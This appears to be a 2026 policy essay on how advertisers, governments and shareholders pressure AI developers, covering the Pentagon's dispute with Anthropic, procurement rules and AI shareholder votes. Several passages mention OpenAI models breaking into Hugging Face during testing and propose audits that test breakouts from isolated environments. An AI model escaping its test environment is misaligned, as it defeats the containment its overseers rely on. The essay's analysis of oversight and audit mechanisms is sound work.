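Businesses can also put pressure on a technology company directly. In June 2020 a group of civil rights organisations asked businesses not to advertise on Facebook in July because it did too little about hate speech. Over a thousand companies, including Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks, joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's share price fell by about 8% in one day, cutting its market value by $56 billion, but recovered within weeks.

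Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses that could not easily reach customers elsewhere. According to the analytics firm Pathmatics, the hundred biggest spenders supplied only about 6% of Facebook's advertising revenue in 2019. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees that the boycotting advertisers would be back "soon enough". Revenue in the quarter that included the boycott was 22% higher than a year earlier.

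The campaign had made ten demands. Facebook agreed to label some rule-breaking posts by politicians, created a senior civil rights role and accepted an outside audit of how it kept advertisements away from harmful content. The audit mattered most to the advertisers, who did not want their brands beside racist posts. As with AI, the customers won better protection for their own interests than for the public's.

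Advertisers who act together also run a legal risk. In August 2024 X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued an industry group called the Global Alliance for Responsible Media and several advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott. The group closed within days, saying it could not afford the case. Banks that agreed to shun an AI developer might face a similar lawsuit. McDonald's and Home Depot made their promises separately, which is legally safer and still lets competitors copy them.

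### What a standard for AI could require

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models, one of them unreleased, rather than while a customer was using a finished product. A useful standard would therefore need to cover how a developer trains and tests its models. The cage-free pledges similarly covered how hens were kept, rather than the eggs themselves. The following terms would be precise enough for a purchasing department to copy into a contract.

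| What the developer would promise | How somebody could check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Test dangerous abilities only in environments cut off from real systems | Try to break out of the test environment | A security firm with access to the lab |
| Tell customers within three days about any model that gets out | Compare the reports with the lab's own records | An auditor, with staff free to report omissions |
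| Get an outside evaluation before using a more capable model, even internally | Compare the date and scope of the evaluation with the model's first use | An evaluator such as METR, or a government institute |

A developer could meet all of these requirements and still build something catastrophic, just as a farm can give up cages and still treat its animals badly. The requirements would also depend on access that labs now grant voluntarily. A large customer could require that access in its contract and, as in Florida, commit in advance to stop buying if the checkers reported a serious breach. Engineers at the lab would have to be able to contact the checkers in confidence, because outsiders will miss much of what happens on a company's computers.

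Some groups are already writing standards. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance began a project to write auditable controls for catastrophic risks. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* plans trial audits in 2027 and a finished text that December, with funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Buyers who already use the alliance's questionnaire could add the new controls with little effort. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed levels of assurance that range from brief outside testing to checks strict enough for rival governments to trust. The institute does not yet have anything like the Fair Food Standards Council's power to take away a supplier's customers.

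Finding buyers to demand the standard may be harder than writing it. Anthropic relies so much on its five largest customers that even two of them could get its attention. But technology companies that invest in a lab or resell its models would lose money by cutting it off. Banks, drug companies and universities are well known and have less to lose, and campaigners could press them as they once pressed McDonald's.

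These buyers would also have less bargaining power than McDonald's had. A tomato grower needs the restaurant chains more than they need any one grower, but only a few companies make the best AI models, and a bank that gave them up might fall behind its competitors. The first version of a standard would therefore need terms that at least one leading developer was willing to meet. Customers could then switch to that developer without giving up much quality, and its rivals would lose sales until they accepted the same terms.

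## What happens when governments use their buying power on AI developers?

Like any customer, a government can refuse to buy from an AI developer whose terms it dislikes, but it can also restrict what its other suppliers use. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did both to Anthropic. It wanted the company to loosen its limits on how its AI is used, which is the opposite of what most campaigners want.

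### The contract and the two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for these agencies, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it never allowed them to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. This history comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of two lawsuits over the dispute.

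In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

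Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

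Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin observed in the California court's preliminary order of March 2026 that this would disqualify a defence contractor for running its customer service chatbot on Claude. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

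### What each side argued

Amodei had explained Anthropic's position in emails to the Pentagon. He thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

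The argument about reliability is the more natural one for a supplier to make, since Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. That argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The argument about surveillance is a judgement about gaps in the law, which Congress would normally settle. Congress had not done so, but the Pentagon could still reasonably ask why a company should settle it instead.

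The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

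He was also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

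Michael made a fair point that a commander under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone, but that is a reason to buy a different model. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could stop buying Claude without damaging the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The fear of sabotage has less support. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It enforced its two limits only through the contract. But it could train different behaviour into the next version of Claude, and this possibility mattered a great deal in the second lawsuit.

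### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The results so far conflict.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
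| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the administration had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

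Some of Lin's best evidence came from Michael. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here". It is hard to believe he feared sabotage from a company he was about to sign with. Lin objected only to the punishment, so she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court control of military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

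In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves, so the company might stop a future version from doing something the military considers necessary. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

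Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulation" covered only deliberate deception, because the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and being treated as a security threat.

Henderson's worry seems justified. Every developer shapes its models through training and might include limits that the Pentagon dislikes. If the majority is right, a developer that refuses a contract term risks much more than the contract. The Pentagon would still have to show that it reasonably feared a loss of function, and a dispute over price would not be enough.

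On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

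For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had already retreated from that order in court, saying contractors could use Claude in work for other customers.

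### What Anthropic lost and gained

Even at its maximum value, the contract would have brought in only about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

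More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The court record supports only a forecast of losses on that scale. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, and a company suing over a designation has an incentive to estimate the damage generously.

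Anthropic also gained customers from ChatGPT in the days after its refusal. Its valuation rose, and the government cited this as evidence that the company had not suffered. Lin answered that her order had protected the company. Claude was already growing quickly before February, so nobody can say whether the dispute helped or hurt Anthropic overall. The dispute did not ruin the company, which completed a record share offering while still under one designation.

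The government also kept using some of Anthropic's products. In April the company offered Mythos, a new model, to help defend important software against hackers. News reports cited by Lin indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began using it. Anthropic kept some leverage because officials wanted this model badly enough to overlook the dispute.

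### Rivals that accepted the terms

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced its deal within hours of the designation, and later Google.

Replacing Claude still took about seven months, during which the military depended on a company that its leaders had called a security risk. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September officials expected to move the last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all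 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a worse model or try to compel a company by law. Hegseth had threatened compulsion, so a united refusal might have failed too. But he would have had to publicly defend compulsion against the whole industry instead of one company he could call "woke", as Trump did.

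A government could also use its buying power to get stricter safety tests. It could refuse to buy from developers that rejected the tests, provided that at least one good developer accepted them.

### The rules for US federal purchases

The rules for civilian agencies call for more documentation from developers and, increasingly, for fewer restrictions. Most come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending.

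| Rule | What it means for developers |
|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025), on using AI | Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and keep a human in charge, so they need developers to supply the evidence |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), on buying AI | Developers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must make it practical for an agency to change supplier |
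| OMB memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025), on "unbiased AI" | Developers of language models must provide a usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers |
| Draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (March 2026) | Developers would license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and their systems could not refuse requests because of the developer's own policies |

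The April memoranda exclude national security systems, so they did not apply to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They classify AI as high-impact when an agency relies on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum practices for such systems or stop using them, though agency officials can grant waivers. These protections are useful to the public, but they cover how an agency uses a finished product and do not restrict how a lab trains or contains a new model.

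The December memorandum carries out an executive order against "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and forbids developers to build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A developer that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

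Buyers can sensibly demand accuracy, but the order's choice of diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of bias is itself political, and people will disagree about whether many answers are neutral. In practice, a developer can do much of what the rules require by disclosing how it instructs and evaluates its model.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, released its draft clause a week after the break with Anthropic. The clause would bring terms like the Pentagon's to civilian agencies. Contractors objected, and the agency gave them more time to comment. As drafted, the clause could affect safety training as well as written policies, because a model that refuses a dangerous request is usually following a rule its developer chose.

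The government's influence as a customer has little to do with how much it pays. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, evidently because they wanted the access and the endorsement more than the revenue.

### Purchasing rules meant to protect the public

Since 2024 California's state agencies have had to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it, and suppliers have had to disclose when their products contain it. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which AI companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also told the state to make its own assessment when the federal government designates a company a supply chain risk. A developer that loses federal business because it keeps limits on how its AI is used could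 therefore still sell to California.

A rule that applies only to high-risk AI achieves little if agencies can decide that they have none, and there is some reason to doubt their self-assessments. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that California had surveyed nearly 200 state bodies about high-risk automated systems, and none said they used one. Yet the prisons department used software to score inmates' risk of reoffending, and the state's unemployment agency had used an algorithm to flag suspected fraud.

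The European Commission hosts model contract clauses that any public body can attach to an AI purchase. They are based on clauses written by the city of Amsterdam, and a 2025 revision aligned them with the AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and cooperate with audits. A shorter version covers other systems. The clauses let a town council demand terms it could not have drafted itself. But they are voluntary, and a council buying a standard chatbot may have to accept the developer's contract instead.

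**The United Kingdom.** British guidance from 2020 advises officials to assess an AI system's risks before seeking suppliers and to avoid depending on one supplier. It does not bind developers. The government also requires central departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in important decisions or in dealing with the public. It had published only 33 by January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that March. The number has grown since, but the requirement, though compulsory, had little effect while nobody enforced it.

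There seems to be no public evidence that any of these rules has changed how a frontier lab trains or tests its models. That is a demanding standard to judge them by, because they are recent and were mostly meant to prevent unfair decisions and bad contracts. Still, a campaigner worried about catastrophic risks could not cite them as a success.

### Energy Star computers

Government purchasing has changed a technology industry before. In June 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency created Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers and monitors that switched to a low-power mode when idle. At first, a machine qualified if it used no more than 30 watts in that mode. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, with limited exceptions. The government was then the world's largest buyer of computer equipment,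 spending about $4 billion a year.

By around 2000, roughly 80% of the computers, 95% of the monitors and nearly all the printers sold in North America qualified. The order was not the only cause, since several large manufacturers had joined the programme before Clinton signed it, and laptops already used similar technology. But it gave the other manufacturers a good reason to follow, and making one efficient model for everybody was cheaper than making a separate one for the government.

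The government changed the computers that manufacturers sold more than how people used them, so the saving in electricity was smaller than one would expect from the sales figures. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked offices at night and found that most of the desktop computers left running had not gone to sleep, often because someone had switched off the sleep feature.

An AI rule could spread in the same way if developers found it easier to apply everywhere. A requirement to report serious incidents to customers within a fixed time is a good candidate, because a lab needs only one reporting system. The General Services Administration's draft clause already includes a 72-hour deadline. Limits on use are less likely to spread. Anthropic made separate models and a separate policy for national security customers, so a government can obtain looser or stricter terms without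 changing everyone else's.

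## How have shareholders voted on AI risk?

Shareholders who dislike how a company handles AI can sell their shares or put a request to a vote of all shareholders at the annual meeting. In spring 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on at least ten requests about AI and rejected them all. Support averaged 7.6%, down from 21.4% two years earlier, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that investors pay for advice on how to vote.

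### How a request reaches the ballot

Most of these requests depend on Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted in 1942. The rule requires a listed company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. A shareholder qualifies by holding at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal and the argument for it must fit into 500 words.

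The SEC's rule on shareholder proposals lists 13 grounds on which a company can exclude one. For example, a company can argue that the proposal interferes with its ordinary business or asks for something the company has largely done already. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff first. Sponsors also withdraw many proposals in return for a promise from the company, which is often what they wanted when they filed.

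If the proposal goes to a vote, the board prints a reply beside it and nearly always recommends voting against it. Much of the stock belongs to funds that own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot, so the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have considerable influence. The result is usually only advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, though this can be awkward because the same shareholders elect the directors.

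A company can temporarily exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject in the past five years and support in the latest vote was below a set threshold. The threshold is 5% if they have voted on it once in that period, 15% if twice and 25% if three or more times.

### The first votes on AI

In December 2023 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that often files proposals on social issues, asked Microsoft to report every year on the risks of misinformation from its AI. The proposal won 21% of the vote. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, asked Apple to disclose how it used AI in its business and what ethical guidelines it followed. Apple replied that such a report could reveal its plans to competitors, but the proposal won 37.5% of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June, a year after Hollywood's writers and actors went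 on strike partly over AI.

These were high figures for proposals a board opposed. But the unions mainly asked about the use of AI at work, so the votes are weak evidence that investors were worried about the dangers of the most capable models.

Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, which lowers these averages compared with the results at Apple and Netflix.

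### What sponsors asked for in 2026

Five of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot concerned AI or the data centres that run it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, an analysis of the company's filings, sets out who sponsored them and how the board replied.

| Request | Sponsor | Support | The board's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | Its rules on AI and data already provide thorough oversight |
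| Commission an outside assessment of how to reduce false information from AI | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | It already manages the risk under its AI Principles |
| Explain how it will meet its climate goals as data centres use more power | Trillium and others | 7.3% | Its environmental reports cover this |
| Make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI | The United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | The board has technical expertise and a new risk committee |
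| Report on the water used in developing AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | Its sustainability reports cover this |

The most popular of the five came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that wanted Alphabet to assess the risks that improper use of other people's data would pose to its business and the public. Investors on the left who worry about privacy or copyright could support that as easily as investors on the right. Two other conservative proposals, about viewpoint diversity and moderating political content, got about 0.2% of the vote each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The centre's data proposal also got about 36% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2024.

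Vancity, the investment arm of a Canadian credit union, argued that false answers from AI expose Alphabet to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Its statement, printed in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, cites a finding that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. It also mentions that Google withdrew its Gemma model from one platform after a US senator complained that the model had invented criminal allegations about her. (PRI is an investor network that keeps a database of proposals.)

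In October 2025, Alphabet removed oversight of civil and human rights from its committees' written duties, according to the supporting statement in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The church pension plan objected because it thought this left nobody on the board clearly responsible for what AI might do to users.

In 2026, the AI proposal with the most shareholder support at the three companies was one at Amazon on how data centres and AI would affect its ability to meet its targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It received 18.4% of the vote. A proposal for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI received almost no votes. Microsoft's ballot in December 2025 included a request for a report on censorship in generative AI, a concern mostly on the political right.

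None of the ten proposals at Alphabet was about losing control of AI or about superintelligence, and Glass Lewis does not mention any such proposals at Amazon or Meta. The pension plan's proposal came closest, but it concentrates on human rights and legal liability. A proposal has 500 words to persuade fund managers who must justify their votes financially, and the cost of lawsuits over false AI answers is easier to estimate than the cost of a catastrophe.

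The timing may also have affected the votes, because the three meetings took place a few weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A shareholder could now cite that accident when asking Alphabet to report how it isolates its models during dangerous tests. The report would cost little to write, though Alphabet might reasonably want to keep some details from hackers.

### Counting votes without the founders

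Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares, which insiders hold almost entirely, carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. This gave Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.9% of the votes at its 2026 meeting. Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% at Meta's. At each company, the founders own less than 20% of the business.

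If they vote against a proposal, the published result understates its support among everyone else. The simplest correction is:

support among other shareholders = votes in favour ÷ (100% − founders' share of votes)

At Alphabet, 31.2% of the votes supported giving every share an equal vote. Dividing this by the 47.1% of voting power held by shareholders other than the founders gives an estimate of 66% support among those outside shareholders. The estimate assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposal, which is likely, and that every outside shareholder voted, which is false. Because most unvoted shares belong to outside shareholders, support among those who voted must be higher than 66%.

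Alphabet's figures allow a better estimate of support among shareholders other than the founders. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes for, against or abstaining on each shareholder proposal, of which the founders held about 7.50 billion and everyone else 4.87 billion. The equal voting proposal received 3.85 billion votes in favor, equal to 79% of the non-founder total, and the proposal on AI training data received 1.51 billion, or 31%.

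| | Equal votes for every share | Report on AI training data |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, published result | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Alphabet without the founders, if everyone else voted | 66% | 26% |
| Alphabet without the founders, votes cast only | 79% | 31% |
| Alphabet without any Class B shares | 96% | 38% |
| Meta, published result | 26.5% | 10.2% |
| Meta without its founder, if everyone else voted | 68% | 26% |

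*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the 96% and 38% by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board. These figures measure opinion among ordinary Class A shareholders, since a few other insiders hold Class B shares too.

No proposal can pass at Alphabet against the founders' wishes. If every outside vote cast in 2026 had gone to the same proposal, it would have reached only 39%. The founders overruled a large majority of the other owners on the proposal for equal voting rights. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because about seven in ten outside votes went against even the most popular one or abstained. Vancity's proposal received 24% of outside votes, and the pension plan's received 9%.

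The founders' votes also make it much harder for a proposal to return to the ballot than it would be at a company with ordinary shares. After two votes, a proposal needs 15% of the total to be eligible again, which at Alphabet means about 38% of outside votes. After a third, it needs 25%, or about 64% of outside votes. The training data proposal got just over 12% in both 2025 and 2026, so Alphabet could leave it off the ballot in 2027. Meta could do the same with its version.

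### Why support fell

Average support fell between 2025 and 2026, mostly because sponsors added new proposals that few shareholders voted for, such as the report on water and the workers' council. Support for repeated proposals barely changed. The training data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while the emissions proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

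The larger fall from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain. Big fund managers had become much less willing to support environmental and social proposals, but most of that change came too early. BlackRock, the largest, supported 47% of such proposals in the year to mid-2021 and about 4% in the year to mid-2024, yet AI proposals still averaged 21% support in spring 2024. In February 2025 the SEC warned large investors that they could face heavier disclosure duties if they pressed companies to adopt social policies, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies. That fits the timing better, but there is no direct evidence that it changed votes on AI.

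By then, companies had also published more about how they manage AI, which made it more believable when they said they were already doing what a proposal requested. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders want boards to oversee AI but will not tell them how unless the proposal's sponsor has found a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

Alphabet's outside shareholders were willing to vote against the board even though net income rose by 32% in 2025, to $132 billion. Most of them wanted equal voting rights, and only about 41% of the votes outside Class B approved of how the company paid its executives. Satisfaction with profits and general support for management therefore probably don't explain their votes on the AI proposals. They seem to have considered those proposals separately and found them unconvincing.

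### What losing proposals have achieved

A proposal can succeed without a majority, or even a vote. In 2022 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its stated principles, including those on AI. They withdrew the request after Microsoft promised to disclose more about its political work, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022).

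A larger group of religious and other investors has since asked Microsoft to assess whether its checks can stop customers, including armies, from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. The proposal won over 26% of the vote in December 2025. About a month earlier, Microsoft had added a notice to its proxy statement announcing stronger human rights checks and a portal, Trusted Technology Review, where employees can raise concerns about how customers use its products.

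The staff protests and the press reports about Unit 8200, the Israeli surveillance agency, had already given Microsoft reason to act. But it announced these changes in a document addressed to shareholders who were about to vote, so the proposal probably influenced their timing and perhaps their content. This is the best example so far of a shareholder proposal on AI contributing to a change in policy.

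The sponsors were not satisfied and filed again. In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes the summary for omitting the inquiry's methods and not revealing whether the surveillance data helped to choose targets in Gaza. The 56 sponsors now own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. That is about 0.01% of the company, so the result will depend on the large funds. Shareholders vote on 8 December 2026.

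One of the sponsors reports that a similar proposal at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and immigration authorities, won 56% of the votes not held by insiders. If that is right, outside investors will support a demand about AI when they can see who uses the product and for what. Both proposals resemble the campaigns by Google's and Microsoft's staff more than a campaign about superintelligence.

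Some apparent victories for shareholders were coincidences. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the 21% vote on misinformation, but it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the pension plan's proposal led Alphabet to create a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, before the vote. But in the proposal, the sponsors criticize changes Alphabet made to its committees that same month, so they must have written it afterwards.

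All these gains required little of Microsoft. It can provide a portal or a summary report without giving up a customer, and no shareholder vote has yet led a company to delay or abandon a model.

### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the SEC's staff for a letter saying they saw no reason to object. The letters had no legal force, but companies rarely excluded anything without one. In October 2025 Microsoft left out a proposal for an independent chairman while the government was shut down and the SEC could not answer. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) described the exclusion as rare.

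On 17 November the SEC's staff announced that they would give no opinion on most exclusions of shareholder proposals until the following autumn. They said they were short of time and people after the shutdown, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). A company could still get a letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff would not check the claim. They stopped sending those letters too in August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). The rule still applied, but a shareholder who thought a company had broken it would now normally have to sue.

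Amazon's ballot shows the difference this made. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude five, sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. If a third of those had gone to a vote, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on two or three more proposals.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that none of the "dire predictions" about the change had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. Evidence from the big technology companies partly supports him. Amazon tried to exclude fewer proposals than the year before, Alphabet tried to exclude one, as in 2025, and Meta tried to exclude none. But the SEC's staff had mattered mainly because they sometimes refused requests to exclude proposals, and they were no longer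 refusing Amazon's.

### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law, or each company's bylaws where state law allows it, would then determine whether a company had to print shareholders' proposals.

The SEC's main argument is legal. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that Congress never authorised the commission to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that this power belongs to the state where a company is incorporated. He denies that he wants to silence shareholders and expects states to compete to write sensible rules of their own. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that the federal rule has discouraged states from developing such laws. The commission estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6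 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal.

Opponents reply that the SEC counted the costs but put no value on the benefits. In *Lobby Day* (2026), the shareholder activist James McRitchie calls proposals a cheap early warning of problems and cites research in which shares gained about 1.3% when a proposal on corporate governance passed. That research is a good reply to the SEC's calculation, but it is little help in judging AI proposals, because they have not been passing and mostly ask for reports.

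McRitchie also points out that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. Competition between states could therefore favour whichever state protects managers most. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that people in the market spoke of such a "race to bottom". Texas has already moved in that direction with a 2025 law that lets listed companies there require a proposal's sponsor to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company. A church pension fund might meet the $1 million threshold, but an ordinary saver with $2,000 of shares could not.

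A second change would affect proposals that a company leaves off its ballot but a shareholder raises at the meeting anyway. Most shareholders do not attend and instead give the company a proxy, which is permission to vote on their behalf. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the company could use those proxies to vote against the proposal unless the shareholder had ticked a box forbidding it. Atkins considers this an improvement because shareholders currently have no such box. McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent, and most people probably would not notice the box.

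The SEC also wants to abolish the notices in which large shareholders publicly urge others to vote a certain way. Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one to make its case against Microsoft. Campaigners could still publish their arguments on their own websites, but fewer fund managers would see them there.

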